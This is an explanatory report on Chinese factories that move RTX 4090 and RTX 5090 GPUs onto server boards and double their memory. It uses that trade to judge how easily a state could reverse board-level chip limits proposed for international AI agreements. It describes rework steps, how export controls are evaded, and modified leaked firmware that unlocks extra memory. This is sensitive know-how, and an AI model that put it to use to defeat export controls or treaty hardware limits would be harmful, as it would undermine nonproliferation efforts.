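# Chinese GPU rework shops and how easily a state could undo board-level downgrades of AI chips

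## How a graphics card is built, and what it means to downgrade one

A graphics card is a circuit board built around a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. GPUs were first built to draw video games, but the same arithmetic suits artificial intelligence (AI). Developers now train and run most large AI models on GPUs or other accelerators, which are chips built or sold for AI and data-centre computing. The American company Nvidia designs both gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, and accelerators, such as the A100, H100 and H200.

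Rebuilding this hardware has become a trade in China. Workshops and factories move GPUs onto new circuit boards, double the memory of gaming cards, and repair accelerators that Nvidia may not sell to Chinese customers without a US licence. Electronics workers call this rework, which means taking parts off a finished board and soldering on the same parts or different ones.

The rework trade matters to arms control because some researchers who want international agreements on AI have proposed limiting what chips can do, so that states could keep their hardware but give up its most dangerous uses. Such a limit would achieve little if the owner could remove it in an afternoon. Rework shops change and restore chip hardware commercially, and their results give some idea of what a government with far more money could do.

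### The parts of a card

The computing happens in the die, a flat piece of silicon. The RTX 4090's die, which Nvidia calls AD102, has an area of 609 square millimetres and 76.3 billion transistors, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp.

A bare die is fragile, and its electrical contacts are too close together for an ordinary circuit board, so the manufacturer mounts it on a small base. Wiring inside the base spreads the contacts out to a grid of solder balls on the underside. The sealed unit is called the package. When repairers move a GPU from one board to another, they move the whole package without opening it, although they call this a "die transplant".

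The package sits on the board, a sheet of insulating material with many layers of copper wiring inside it. The wiring determines which of the package's contacts are connected to anything. For example, a die may contain working circuits for a fast link to other GPUs, but those circuits do nothing on a board without the matching wires. Moving a package to a different board can therefore change what a card can do without any change to the silicon.

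The power supply takes up much of the board's surface. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts while its die runs at roughly one volt, so the regulators around the package must deliver several hundred amperes and hold the voltage steady when the load changes suddenly. These parts run hot and sometimes fail, and a repairer can replace them without disturbing the package.

Connectors join the card to the rest of the computer. A gaming card has an edge connector for PCI Express, the standard link to the computer's main processor, plus sockets for a power cable and monitors. Accelerators for large data centres often come as flat modules with no monitor sockets. Several of these modules plug into a carrier board, which supplies their power and carries NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link between GPUs. The RTX 4090 has no NVLink connector, so 4090s in the same machine exchange data over PCI Express, which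 is slower.

The last part is the firmware, the low-level code that configures the chip at start-up, often called the VBIOS on a graphics card. It is usually stored in a small chip on the board and includes clock speeds, power limits and settings for the particular memory chips fitted. Modern GPUs check the firmware for the maker's cryptographic signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and reject code without one. Firmware that passes this check is called signed firmware. The storage chip is easy to reach and rewrite, but the signature check runs inside the die, so soldering can't bypass it.

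### Why some memory is on the board and some is in the package

A GPU needs its own memory, known as VRAM, to hold whatever it is working on. For an AI model that means chiefly the parameters, the numbers that the model has learned. Two properties matter. Capacity determines how large a model fits on one card, and bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and die, often determines how fast the model runs. Bandwidth depends on the number of data lines and the speed of each:

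bandwidth in gigabytes per second = bus width in bits × gigabits per second on each line ÷ 8

The bus width is the total number of data lines. An RTX 4090 has 384 of them, each carrying 21 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,008 gigabytes per second.

Gaming cards use GDDR, graphics memory that comes as separate chips. Each chip has 32 data lines, few enough to run as ordinary copper traces across a couple of centimetres of board. GDDR gets its bandwidth by driving these lines very fast. The chips are fairly cheap and sit exposed around the GPU package, where a technician with a hot-air station can replace them.

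Data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The manufacturer stacks four to sixteen memory dies, connects them with vertical wires through the silicon, and gives the stack 1,024 data lines (2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4). Each line runs more slowly than a GDDR line, but there are so many that a single HBM3E stack can reach about 1.2 terabytes per second, more than all the memory of an RTX 4090 together. A circuit board cannot carry thousands of such fine, closely spaced wires, so the manufacturer places the stacks within millimetres of the GPU die, on a shared slab of silicon called an interposer, and seals everything into one package.

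GDDR is much easier to rework than HBM because changing it only requires work on the board. Changing HBM means opening the package and separating parts that a chip-packaging plant joined under factory conditions. The connections between those parts are far too small for ordinary soldering tools.

### Memory channels and capacity

The die reaches its GDDR through memory channels, each of them a group of 32 data lines. (The technical standards subdivide these groups further, which makes no difference to the sum.) A card's capacity follows from three numbers:

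capacity = (bus width ÷ 32) × chips per channel × capacity per chip

The standard RTX 4090 has a 384-bit memory bus, which is made up of 12 channels of 32 bits each. Each channel has one 2-gigabyte (GB) memory chip, so the card has 12 × 1 × 2 GB = 24 GB of memory.

The number of memory chips per channel and the capacity of each chip are choices about the board and what goes on it. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada Generation, a card for professional workstations, has the same AD102 die and 384-bit bus as the RTX 4090, but TechPowerUp lists it with 48 GB of memory. Each of its 12 channels connects to two 2 GB chips, with memory on both faces of the board (the clamshell layout). The die can therefore handle twice the memory that an RTX 4090 has. Bandwidth does not double, because the two chips on a channel share its 32 lines.

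The same formula applies to downgrades. Removing six of an RTX 4090's twelve memory chips would cut it to 12 GB, but would also close six channels and halve its bandwidth. Replacing all twelve with 1 GB chips would give the same 12 GB at full bandwidth. The two cards would look the same if only their capacity were listed, but the first would run most AI models at roughly half the speed of the second. In both cases the die keeps all its memory circuits, so anyone with 2 GB chips, the tools to solder them and firmware that supports them could reverse the downgrade.

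### Four places where a limit can sit

A downgrade is any deliberate reduction in what a chip can do. Manufacturers downgrade chips all the time, mostly for commercial reasons. It lets them sell one die as several products at several prices, and still sell a die with a manufacturing flaw. A government or a treaty body could use the same methods. There are four places to put the limit.

The board is the outermost layer, where the maker can limit a card by leaving parts off, removing them, or leaving wires unconnected. The missing memory chips in the example above are one such limit, and a missing connector for fast links is another. To undo this kind of limit, a repairer fits the missing part or moves the package to a more complete board.

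Firmware can limit a card without leaving any physical trace. A common example is a power cap, where the card has the regulators and cooling to run at 450 watts but a number in its firmware stops it at 300. If the chip accepts any firmware, the owner can remove the limit in minutes by changing that number, on one card or on ten thousand. If it accepts only signed firmware, the owner needs the maker's key, a suitable version that the maker has already signed, or a flaw in the check. Firmware is the least predictable of the four because a single flaw, once found, may let owners remove the limit from every card of that model.

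The maker can also set limits with fuses in the die, which are tiny one-time-programmable elements that are usually set at the factory and that nobody can reset. Chip companies commonly use them to disable parts of a die permanently. For example, by TechPowerUp's count, the RTX 6000 Ada has 18,176 working shading units, the small processors that do the arithmetic, out of 18,432 on the die. Moving the package to another board does not restore the other 256, because the setting is stored in the die itself.

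The last place a maker can limit a card is the package, by choosing what to seal inside it. Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 GB or 80 GB of HBM. The memory is in the package, next to the die, so work on the board cannot turn the 40 GB version into the 80 GB one.

Strictly, only the first of these is a board-level downgrade. It removes, changes or disconnects parts on the board and leaves the package intact. The term is easy to misapply because a finished card's performance does not show where its weakness comes from. Real downgrades also tend to combine layers. A maker that fits half the memory will normally ship firmware configured for that amount, and a repairer who solders the rest back on may find that the card does not use it or does not start. Undoing one part of a mixed downgrade restores only the capability that part alone was limiting, which may be none.

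### Why an agreement might limit chips and leave them in place

Destroying a chip is the surest way to keep it out of a forbidden AI project, and cutting its power and monitoring it is nearly as sure, but both give up its permitted uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept shutting chips off for emergencies and transitional periods but not as a standing arrangement, because AI systems may by then be creating substantial economic value or supporting critical services. They look for ways to let chips continue permitted work while preventing other uses, especially large training runs, the long computations in which a model acquires its abilities. They assume the adversary is a well-resourced government that has signed the agreement and intends to cheat. A treaty that left chips in use would also need rules for broken and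 surplus ones.

Scher and Thiergart work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation which holds that building very powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. One of the measures they find most promising is a limit on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which groups of chips exchange data. Their example is a pod of 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a very slow link to the outside. The idea relies on the fact that training requires groups to exchange more data than inference, which means running a trained model. When many groups train one model together, each processes its own share of the data and calculates corrections to the model's parameters, known as gradients, which the groups must pool before the next step. Text inference only requires sending a few words in and out.

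By rough arithmetic, a pod's outside link of 10 megabytes per second would limit training far more than serving text. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per gradient, one full set of gradients comes to 140 GB. Sending it over the link would take almost four hours, so ten thousand training steps would take more than four years for communication alone. If the same pod served text to 1,000 people at once, at 50 tokens (word fragments) per second each and four bytes per token, it would need 0.2 megabytes per second, or 2 per cent of the link.

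The gap is not fixed, though, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, by compressing gradients or exchanging them less often. Scher and Thiergart concede that the limit may fail if training practice shifts. The limit could also hurt legitimate users, since images and video need far more bandwidth than text. But the method needs no new chips and no access to anybody's code. Existing networking equipment can impose the limit with minor modifications, and inspectors can use cameras to monitor it. Article VII of a later draft treaty from MIRI also allows restrictions on the bandwidth between chips.

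A more ambitious proposal is hardware that is useful only for inference. Several companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI's *Summary* of the verification work, from March 2026, points out that a determined state might still manage to train on them, even if inefficiently. MIRI has in mind future chips that would make training impractical by design. Chips already in data centres have general-purpose dies, so confining them to inference would mean changing what surrounds the silicon, by cutting links, removing memory or loading restrictive firmware.

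A chip's maker sets its fuses and seals its package before it leaves the factory, so apart from firmware, the limits that a treaty could place on existing chips mostly belong to the board or to the network beyond it. Those are also the limits that a workshop can physically reach. Scher and Thiergart describe a sturdier retrofit, in which a secure second processor sits beside each chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think a version for existing hardware could be ready to fit after less than two years of design and testing. They also discuss offline licensing, where a chip works only for a set period or amount of computing and then needs a new licence from a regulator. To keep its chips running, a state that broke such an agreement would have to defeat the licence before it ran out, which again depends on the security of the chip and hardly at all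 on soldering skill.

### Reversibility

A limit on a chip is more reversible when undoing it takes less time, costs less, and is harder for others to notice.

An estimate of how long it takes to undo a downgrade has to cover a whole stock of chips as well as a single card. A skilled technician might restore one board in a few hours, but a government that wanted to restore 100,000 would first have to find technicians, equipment and parts, and whichever took longest to obtain would set the pace. A firmware downgrade, by contrast, may take months of research to undo on the first card and then a few minutes on each of the others.

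Cost includes parts, labour and the chips that the work ruins. Heat can crack a package or lift its contacts. A shop can tolerate losing one card in twenty if the cards are cheap, but each loss would matter more to a state with a fixed stock of accelerators that it cannot replace. A restored chip may also be slower or less reliable than the original.

Scher and Thiergart propose cameras inside data centres, partly so that inspectors can confirm that nobody is changing the interconnect limits or tampering with the chips. Under that kind of monitoring, even a limit that can be removed in ten minutes has some value, since the other parties would know within the day. The harder case is a state that expels the inspectors and openly restores its chips, because the downgrade then helps only by delaying it. If restoring the chips takes a week, the other governments have a week to respond, and if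 it takes a year, they have time for negotiation, sanctions or a restart of their own programmes.

### The export controls behind the rework trade

The rework trade owes much of its business to US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and widened them a year later. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Nvidia (2023) listed the products that now needed a licence for China: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, the only gaming card. According to the hardware journalist Jarred Walton, the main test was a total processing performance (TPP) score of 4,800 or more. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about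 5,280. Its restriction began on 17 November 2023. Washington loosened the policy in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 as its example, and the A100, H100 and RTX 4090 also fall under both limits. Exporters still need a licence and must meet conditions such as independent testing in the United States. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, the equivalent of some 760 H100s. It also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia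 and Singapore, because of the risk of diversion. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) noted that week that the most advanced American chips remain off limits to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed accelerators to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

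The ban on the RTX 4090 made the gaming card one of the most sought-after pieces of AI hardware in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. The article reports that a user of the Chinese web forum Baidu Tieba visited a factory where workers were removing the AD102 packages and GDDR chips from the cards and soldering both onto boards of a different design.

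## Factories that move RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 chips onto server boards

The factory that the Tieba user visited in November 2023 was one of many starting up in China at the time, according to Tom's Hardware. Leaked photographs show pallets of RTX 4090s made by Gainward and Palit, and others show the same model from Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. These companies buy GPUs from Nvidia and build their own cards around them. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, one picture shows several hundred Palit cards.

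The shipments reportedly reached the factory before the US restriction on the RTX 4090 began, so the cards were probably imported legally. TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023) adds that Nvidia had reportedly moved a large stock of RTX 4090s and AD102 GPUs to China in anticipation of the ban. The factory converted the gaming cards into a form that suited servers.

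The workers kept the GPU package and the memory chips. The bare boards and coolers went to second-hand markets, where some sold for less than $50. A complete RTX 4090 cost more than $2,700 in China at the time, so nearly all the value was in the parts the workers kept.

### The 2025 and 2026 videos

In July 2025 a channel on the Chinese video site Bilibili showed a factory converting the RTX 5090, the successor to the RTX 4090. The newer card has a larger die, GB202, and 32 GB of GDDR7 memory in sixteen chips. Khan wrote in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090* that machines did almost all the work and that the factory had probably converted thousands of cards. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* also noted the large number of RTX 5090s on the shelves.

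Unlike the RTX 4090s of 2023, the RTX 5090 came under US export restrictions as soon as it went on sale, and Khan describes the factory's supply as smuggled. The trade was not especially secretive, though. Around the same time, TechPowerUp reported on photographs from Goofish, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, showing stacks of unbranded cards labelled "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo". Boxes in the background had stickers for RTX 4090 and RTX 4070 blower cards, which TechPowerUp suggested might be there to mislead.

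On 23 October 2026 the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC shared clips that had been circulating on X. Banasiak (2026), in *Karty graficzne idą całymi partiami pod nóż. Gracze mogą tylko płakać*, an article for the Polish site Instalki, describes footage of dozens of workers at dismantling stations and hundreds of finished cards being tested. The donor cards included Asus, Gigabyte and PNY models and many Founders Editions, which Nvidia designs itself. For Banasiak, the biggest puzzle in the footage is where so many restricted cards came from, especially the Founders Editions. The converted cards probably keep their standard 32 GB of memory. Chinese sellers also offer versions with more, but a shortage of memory chips keeps those in the minority.

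Donor cards had become much more expensive by then. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported in September that the cheapest RTX 5090 on sale in the United States cost over $5,000, up from a launch price of $1,999. A month later, the cheapest models from Nvidia's partners cost $8,500, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a summary of a Tom's Hardware article. Nvidia reportedly halted production of the card, according to the same summary, but Banasiak writes that Nvidia denies this.

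Coolers left over from these conversions may also be reaching buyers. TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon* (2026) describes a customer who paid $4,193 for a used Asus card and received one with no GPU or circuit board inside. A conversion factory would leave behind the same kind of empty cooler, although nothing connects this one to a factory.

### Why buyers want two-slot cards

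A gaming card usually works alone in a roomy desktop case, so its maker can fit a very large cooler. Many RTX 4090s have a thick heatsink with three fans and fill up to four of the computer's expansion slots. RTX 5090 coolers commonly take up three or four slots and release most of their heat inside the case, according to Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026). In a server with several of these cards side by side, each would draw in air that its neighbours had already heated.

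The factories fit a blower instead, a cooler with one centrifugal fan in a closed housing. The fan takes in air from the chassis, pushes it along the heatsink and blows it out of the back of the machine. Blowers tend to run hotter and louder than three-fan coolers (Nguyễn, 2026, *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip*), so they make poor gaming cards. Noise matters less in a server, though, and a blower card is only two slots thick. A chassis eight slots wide can hold four blower cards but only two four-slot cards. With RTX 5090s, the blower cards provide 128 GB of GPU memory instead of 64 GB.

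The factories also strip the RTX 5090 Founders Edition, which already fits in two slots, so thickness can't be the only reason for the rework. The card's fans blow air straight through it and out the other side, which works well in a desktop but sends hot air into the next card in a server.

The power connector is another obstacle. Most gaming cards have it on the long upper edge, where the cable needs about 35 millimetres of clearance before it bends, and server cases often lack that space. A cable bent too sharply can make poor contact, and the 16-pin connectors on these cards have a record of melting. The factories' board has the connector at the end of the card instead. In *GeForce RTX 5090 Reportedly Has Easy Availability In China*, Khan repeats a claim from the Bilibili channel behind the 2025 video that one company had deployed nearly 1,000 RTX 4090s and 5090s without any melted connectors.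 The claim comes from someone close to the trade and doesn't include a failure rate for the cards as a whole.

Buyers had few ready-made alternatives. Manli, MSI and AFOX sold RTX 4090s with blower coolers, but these were hard to find in China even before the ban. Nvidia's L40, a server card with the same AD102 die, also needed an export licence. Factory managers told the Financial Times that their main customers were public enterprises and small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled enough accelerators before the October 2023 rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*.

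### How a factory converts a card

Khan reports that the first step on the 2025 line was to check that each donor card worked before disassembly. Without that check, the factory could not tell whether a faulty GPU had arrived that way or been damaged during the work.

Workers then remove the cooler from the board. In the October 2026 footage they do this by hand. Every brand arranges its screws, brackets and heatsinks differently, so a mixed delivery of cards would be awkward to take apart by machine.

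Next, the factory must remove the GPU package and the memory chips from the board. The solder balls that hold them are underneath, where a soldering iron can't reach, so a machine heats the area until the solder melts, at a little under 220 °C for the usual lead-free kind, and then lifts the part straight up. The heating must be even because the package and the board expand at different rates and can warp. An RTX 4090 has 13 parts to move (the GPU and twelve memory chips), and an RTX 5090 has 17.

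A lifted package will not sit flat on a new board because uneven solder remains on its contacts. Technicians clean the contacts and put a fresh ball of solder on each one, which is called reballing. Nguyễn describes this step for the 2026 factory. The GPU package alone has well over a thousand contacts, and one missing ball, or two that have run together, can stop the card from working.

The new board arrives with its own power regulators and connectors. A placement machine positions the GPU and memory, and an oven or heating station melts the solder again. The surface tension of the molten solder corrects slight misalignment by pulling the package into line. This stage is close to ordinary graphics card manufacturing, in which Nvidia's partners receive new, finished GPU packages and solder them to boards.

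The board also needs firmware that matches its parts. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* notes that Chinese custom cards in general need such firmware as well as swapped components. A plain conversion should be the easy case because it keeps the same GPU and the same amount of memory, a combination for which Nvidia has already signed firmware.

Finally, workers attach the blower and test the card. The 2026 footage shows finished cards running on open rigs. According to HKEPC, as relayed in *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks* (Kicevski, 2026), workers run graphics loads and stability checks, then repack the cards for delivery. Running the card hot is important because most solder joints are hidden under the packages, and a weak joint may conduct well when cold but fail once the parts heat up and expand.

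### Skill, automation and losses

The 2025 factory was highly automated. TechRadar lists robotic arms for removing the GPUs, pick-and-place machines for setting them on the new boards, automated soldering equipment, and cameras that checked alignment and build quality. The 2026 footage shows far more people, with dozens of workers at benches, so a factory can evidently run this business with either machines or a large workforce. The equipment is fairly ordinary, since electronics manufacturers use pick-and-place machines and soldering ovens for almost every product.

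Designing the new board is the hardest part of the engineering. A board for the RTX 5090 must carry memory signals on 512 data lines at 28 gigabits per second each, and the lines must be closely matched so that the signals arrive together. It must also supply up to 575 watts. A design mistake would spoil every card, but a good design only has to be made once, and any board manufacturer with suitable equipment can then produce the boards.

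The designers could also start from the blower RTX 4090s already on the market. Tom's Hardware called the 2023 version a "special reference" board, which leaves open who designed it. Several of Nvidia's partners, including Colorful in Shenzhen and Manli in Hong Kong, employ engineers who design graphics cards.

Once the board exists, workers still need skill to set the heating profiles, reball the chips, and work out why a finished card has failed. Someone has to find the right temperatures and timings for each type of card, but an operator can then repeat them all day. Diagnosis is harder to make routine because a bad joint, a dead memory chip or a damaged GPU can cause the same symptom.

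A factory can lose GPUs at several steps. Some donor cards will fail the first test. Moisture trapped in a package can turn to steam during heating and split its layers, and a package removed before all the solder has melted may lose some of its contacts. Later, solder balls can merge or fail to join. If a card fails its final test, the factory can sometimes remove the GPU and try again, but each round of heating adds stress.

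These factories don't need to preserve the old board, which they throw away or sell for a few dollars. They can therefore choose the heating that is gentlest on the chips, even if it damages the board. Repairers have less freedom because they usually want to keep the board, and so would a shop that had to put new parts back on the original board.

None of these reports gives a yield, meaning the share of donor cards that end up as working server cards. Suppose a donor card costs $5,000 and a failed conversion wastes all of it. Failures would then add $263 to the cost of each working card at a yield of 95 per cent, and $1,250 at 80 per cent. An extra $1,250 would be a lot to pay for a new board and cooler when buyers could try to make do with unconverted cards. The trade continued while donor prices more than doubled, which suggests fairly low losses, but this is weak evidence without figures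 for what customers pay.

### How many cards the factories convert

The best throughput figures come from a Financial Times report, which TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) dates to 10 January 2024. One factory manager told the newspaper that his workers had dismantled more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November. Two factory managers and two chip buyers estimated that factories and workshops across the trade were taking apart thousands of cards a month, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*.

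Over 26 working days, 4,000 cards is about 150 a day. If all of them were RTX 4090s, at 13 parts each, the factory would have been lifting and resoldering about 2,000 packages a day. But the manager counted cards that went in, and some may not have become working products.

The fourfold rise from November to December came just after the restriction on the RTX 4090 took effect in mid-November, when Chinese factories had large stocks waiting. November's figure may have been low because the business was just starting. Still, the December figure shows that one commercial factory, with no reported government backing, could handle thousands of cards a month very soon after the ban.

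The evidence for October 2026 is much weaker. The footage shows hundreds of cards. Fox and Lion summarise a Tom's Hardware estimate that Chinese factories convert thousands a day, but caution that it rests on the leaked video. Kicevski writes, more cautiously, that the footage suggests a large operation but doesn't establish how many cards it handles.

The number of cards on test in a short clip gives a factory's daily output only if the length of each test is also known. A factory with 300 cards on its rigs finishes 300 a day if each test takes a full day, but it could finish 3,600 if each test takes two hours and the rigs run around the clock.

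The cost of the donor cards is another check on the estimate. At $5,000 each, 2,000 cards a day would cost about $900 million over three months, more than a third of the $2.4 billion of licensed accelerators that Nvidia sold to China in its latest reported quarter. A grey market of that size is possible, particularly if the estimate covers many factories, but a few minutes of video isn't enough evidence for it. The 2023 figure is older and smaller, but it comes from someone who ran a factory.

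### What the new board changes

The conversions show that GPU packages and memory chips can survive removal from their original boards and work on boards that neither Nvidia nor the card's original maker built. Factories have converted two generations of cards over three years, and customers keep buying them. Designers of a board-level limit therefore can't assume that the GPU will stay on its original board.

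Converting a card does not lift any limit on the chip. TechRadar notes that the GPUs function identically afterwards. A converted RTX 5090 has the same die, the same 32 GB of memory and the same bandwidth; the conversion only makes the card less bulky and moves its power socket. Industry experts who spoke to the Financial Times considered the practice a rough workaround for the shortage of high-end processors. AI Business, citing the same report, says gaming GPUs have two weaknesses for training large language models: they are less capable at high-precision calculations, and the connections between them are slow. A new board helps with neither, because the arithmetic depends on the die and Nvidia left the circuits for NVLink out of the RTX 4090's AD102 chip.

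To comply with the 2023 rules, Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China, which has about 11 per cent fewer working shading units than the RTX 4090 and was expected to be about 5 per cent slower in games. Tom's Hardware reports that factories bought batches of it for testing, but the Financial Times thought that Nvidia's changes might leave it too weak for training large language models. That concern suggests that moving the chip to a new board does not restore the missing units.

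The RTX 5090 D is a similar case. Nvidia reduced its AI performance for the Chinese market, which Khan gives as the reason the converters work with the full RTX 5090. The converters were paying for smuggled cards even though the RTX 5090 D, which has the same die, had been on legal sale in China. If a factory could have restored the performance by changing the board, the RTX 5090 D would have been a cheaper and safer source of chips. The comparison is imperfect because the supply of the RTX 5090 D was uncertain by mid-2025, when TechPowerUp reported that shipments of GB202 dies to China had been cut off.

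## Doubling the memory of the RTX 4090, and the doubtful RTX 5090 versions

The server conversions don't change a card's memory. Other Chinese workshops double it when they replace the board, which turns the 24 GB RTX 4090 into a 48 GB card that Nvidia never sold. This comes close to undoing a downgrade, because Nvidia sells the same die with 48 GB only on more expensive professional cards.

Buyers want the extra memory for larger AI models. Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* lists a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to about four bits each, at 38.9 GB. The owner of a standard RTX 4090 would have to split that model between two cards or keep part of it in the computer's slower main memory. A 48 GB card holds all of it, with about 9 GB left for the text the model is working on.

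### Why the card needs a new board

A workshop can add memory by fitting larger chips or by fitting more of them. The RTX 4090 already has 2 GB chips, and Hardware Corner notes that larger ones of its memory type, GDDR6X, are not readily available. That leaves more chips, two on each of the die's twelve channels:

12 channels × 2 chips × 2 GB = 48 GB

A standard RTX 4090 board has twelve places for memory chips, all on the same side as the GPU, and each place connects to all 32 data lines of one channel. In the clamshell layout, a second chip sits behind the first, on the back of the board, and each uses 16 of those lines. This layout needs solder pads on the back and internal wiring that reaches them. Nobody can add copper layers to a finished board, so the workshop has to move the GPU package to a board with 24 places.

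The Russian YouTube channel Мой Компьютер ("My Computer") took one of the converted cards apart. According to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*, its board closely resembles those of Nvidia's previous generation, particularly the RTX 3090. Like the standard RTX 4090, the RTX 3090 has 24 GB, but it uses 24 chips of 1 GB each, twelve on each side of the board. Nvidia therefore already had a clamshell layout for GDDR6X on a 384-bit bus, and the designers of the new board may have started from it, although Tom's Hardware says this is hard to confirm.

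The reviewer thought the board was well designed, with robust power regulators. Chips on the back face away from the main heatsink, so the maker had covered them with thermal pads and a metal plate. The reviewer linked the cooler's design to Peladin, a Chinese company that makes small PCs and graphics cards. Hardware Corner adds that the memory chips looked new and had consistent dates, while the GPU may have come from a used card.

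### What the conversion costs

The Russian technician VIK-on did the same conversion by hand and published the costs in 2025. As Tom's Hardware reports, a conversion kit sold for about $142 in China. It consisted of a clamshell board, with most of the small parts already in place, and a blower cooler. The buyer had to solder on the GPU and 24 memory chips. Twelve of those came from the original card, and another twelve cost $24 each:

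$142 + (12 × $24) = $430

Adding an RTX 4090 at its launch price of $1,599 brought the total to $2,029. Finished 48 GB cards sold for around $3,320 in China, which left $1,291 for labour, equipment, failures and profit. VIK-on paid less than $430 because he took the extra memory from broken cards.

The profit depends mostly on the price of the donor card, and few buyers in China could get an RTX 4090 for $1,599. At the late-2023 Chinese price of about $2,700, the card and parts come to $3,130, which leaves only $190. If one conversion in twenty failed and ruined both the card and the parts, the cost of each working card would rise to about $3,295, leaving about $25 to pay the technician. Workshops that stayed in business probably bought their GPUs for less. One possible source is cards with dead boards, which are worth little to gamers but may still have working GPUs.

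Other reports from the period give similar selling prices. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* describes a liquid-cooled version, and a Russian shop listed the card that Мой Компьютер tested at the equivalent of $4,400. Muhammad Zuhair pointed out in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's "Modded" GeForce RTX 4090 With 48 GB VRAM Finally Gets Tested* that $3,400 was more than the price of an RTX 5090. Customers were paying extra for an older, slower GPU because it had 16 GB more memory.

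All these prices predate the 2026 memory shortage. Each $10 increase in the price of a memory chip adds $120 to the cost of the conversion. If chips cost three times what VIK-on quoted, the kit and memory would cost $1,006 instead of $430. But the shortage also raises the value of the finished card. The RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's 96 GB workstation card, cost around $10,000 in 2025, according to Wccftech. By September 2026 it cost as much as $16,000 to $18,000, according to *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае* (Dexter, 2026). With official cards at those prices, a conversion could still be profitable even if its memory cost several times more than before.

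### Firmware that accepts the extra memory

An RTX 4090 rebuilt with 24 memory chips needs different firmware as well as new hardware, because the standard firmware describes twelve chips with 24 GB in total.

Nvidia has signed firmware for an AD102 with 48 GB, because the RTX 6000 Ada needs it. That firmware does not suit the converted card, because the RTX 6000 Ada uses plain GDDR6, which is slower and runs cooler than the converted card's GDDR6X. Each GPU also has a device ID, and Tom's Hardware explains that the firmware compares its recorded ID with the chip's when the card starts.

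VIK-on's card ran a modified version of leaked firmware. The firmware describes the clamshell layout and the 48 GB of memory to the GPU but still matches the device ID of an RTX 4090, so Windows and Nvidia's ordinary drivers treat the card as an RTX 4090 with more memory. Tom's Hardware reports that VIK-on loaded the firmware himself, but Harper, in *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*, writes that it was already installed when the board arrived.

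The technique grew out of repair work. When the RTX 20 series was current, enthusiasts found that they could switch off individual memory channels, so a repairer could rescue a card with one bad channel by running it with less memory. This produced cards with unusual capacities, such as an RTX 3090 with 20 GB and an RTX 3070 Ti with 6 GB instead of 8. Firmware modders then realised that they could also raise the capacity.

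The modders probably used material that Nvidia never meant to release. Мой Компьютер traces the firmware changes to a breach in which hackers obtained some of Nvidia's internal tools. TechSpot dates the hack to 2022 and thinks that modders are still using material from it. VIK-on suggests that Nvidia may have leaked the files itself, but Harper presents this as speculation.

It is also unclear how the modified firmware passes the chip's signature check. The tools can reportedly change the memory size without invalidating any checksum or signature. Two explanations are possible, and neither requires the modders to have broken the cryptography. The signature may never have covered the memory settings, in which case Nvidia could fix this in a later generation. Or the leak may have included files that Nvidia had already signed, in which case every chip that accepts those signatures would stay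 vulnerable.

The board and the firmware would therefore be different obstacles for a state. Board designers could start from a layout already used on millions of cards, but a factory has to build a new board for every GPU. The firmware depended on secrets from inside Nvidia, but once somebody had a working version, copying it was free. A treaty that used signed firmware to limit memory would depend on the chipmaker keeping its internal tools secret for as long as the treaty lasted. Criminals have already stolen some of Nvidia's tools, and an intelligence service could try much harder.

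### Other cards with more memory than Nvidia gave them

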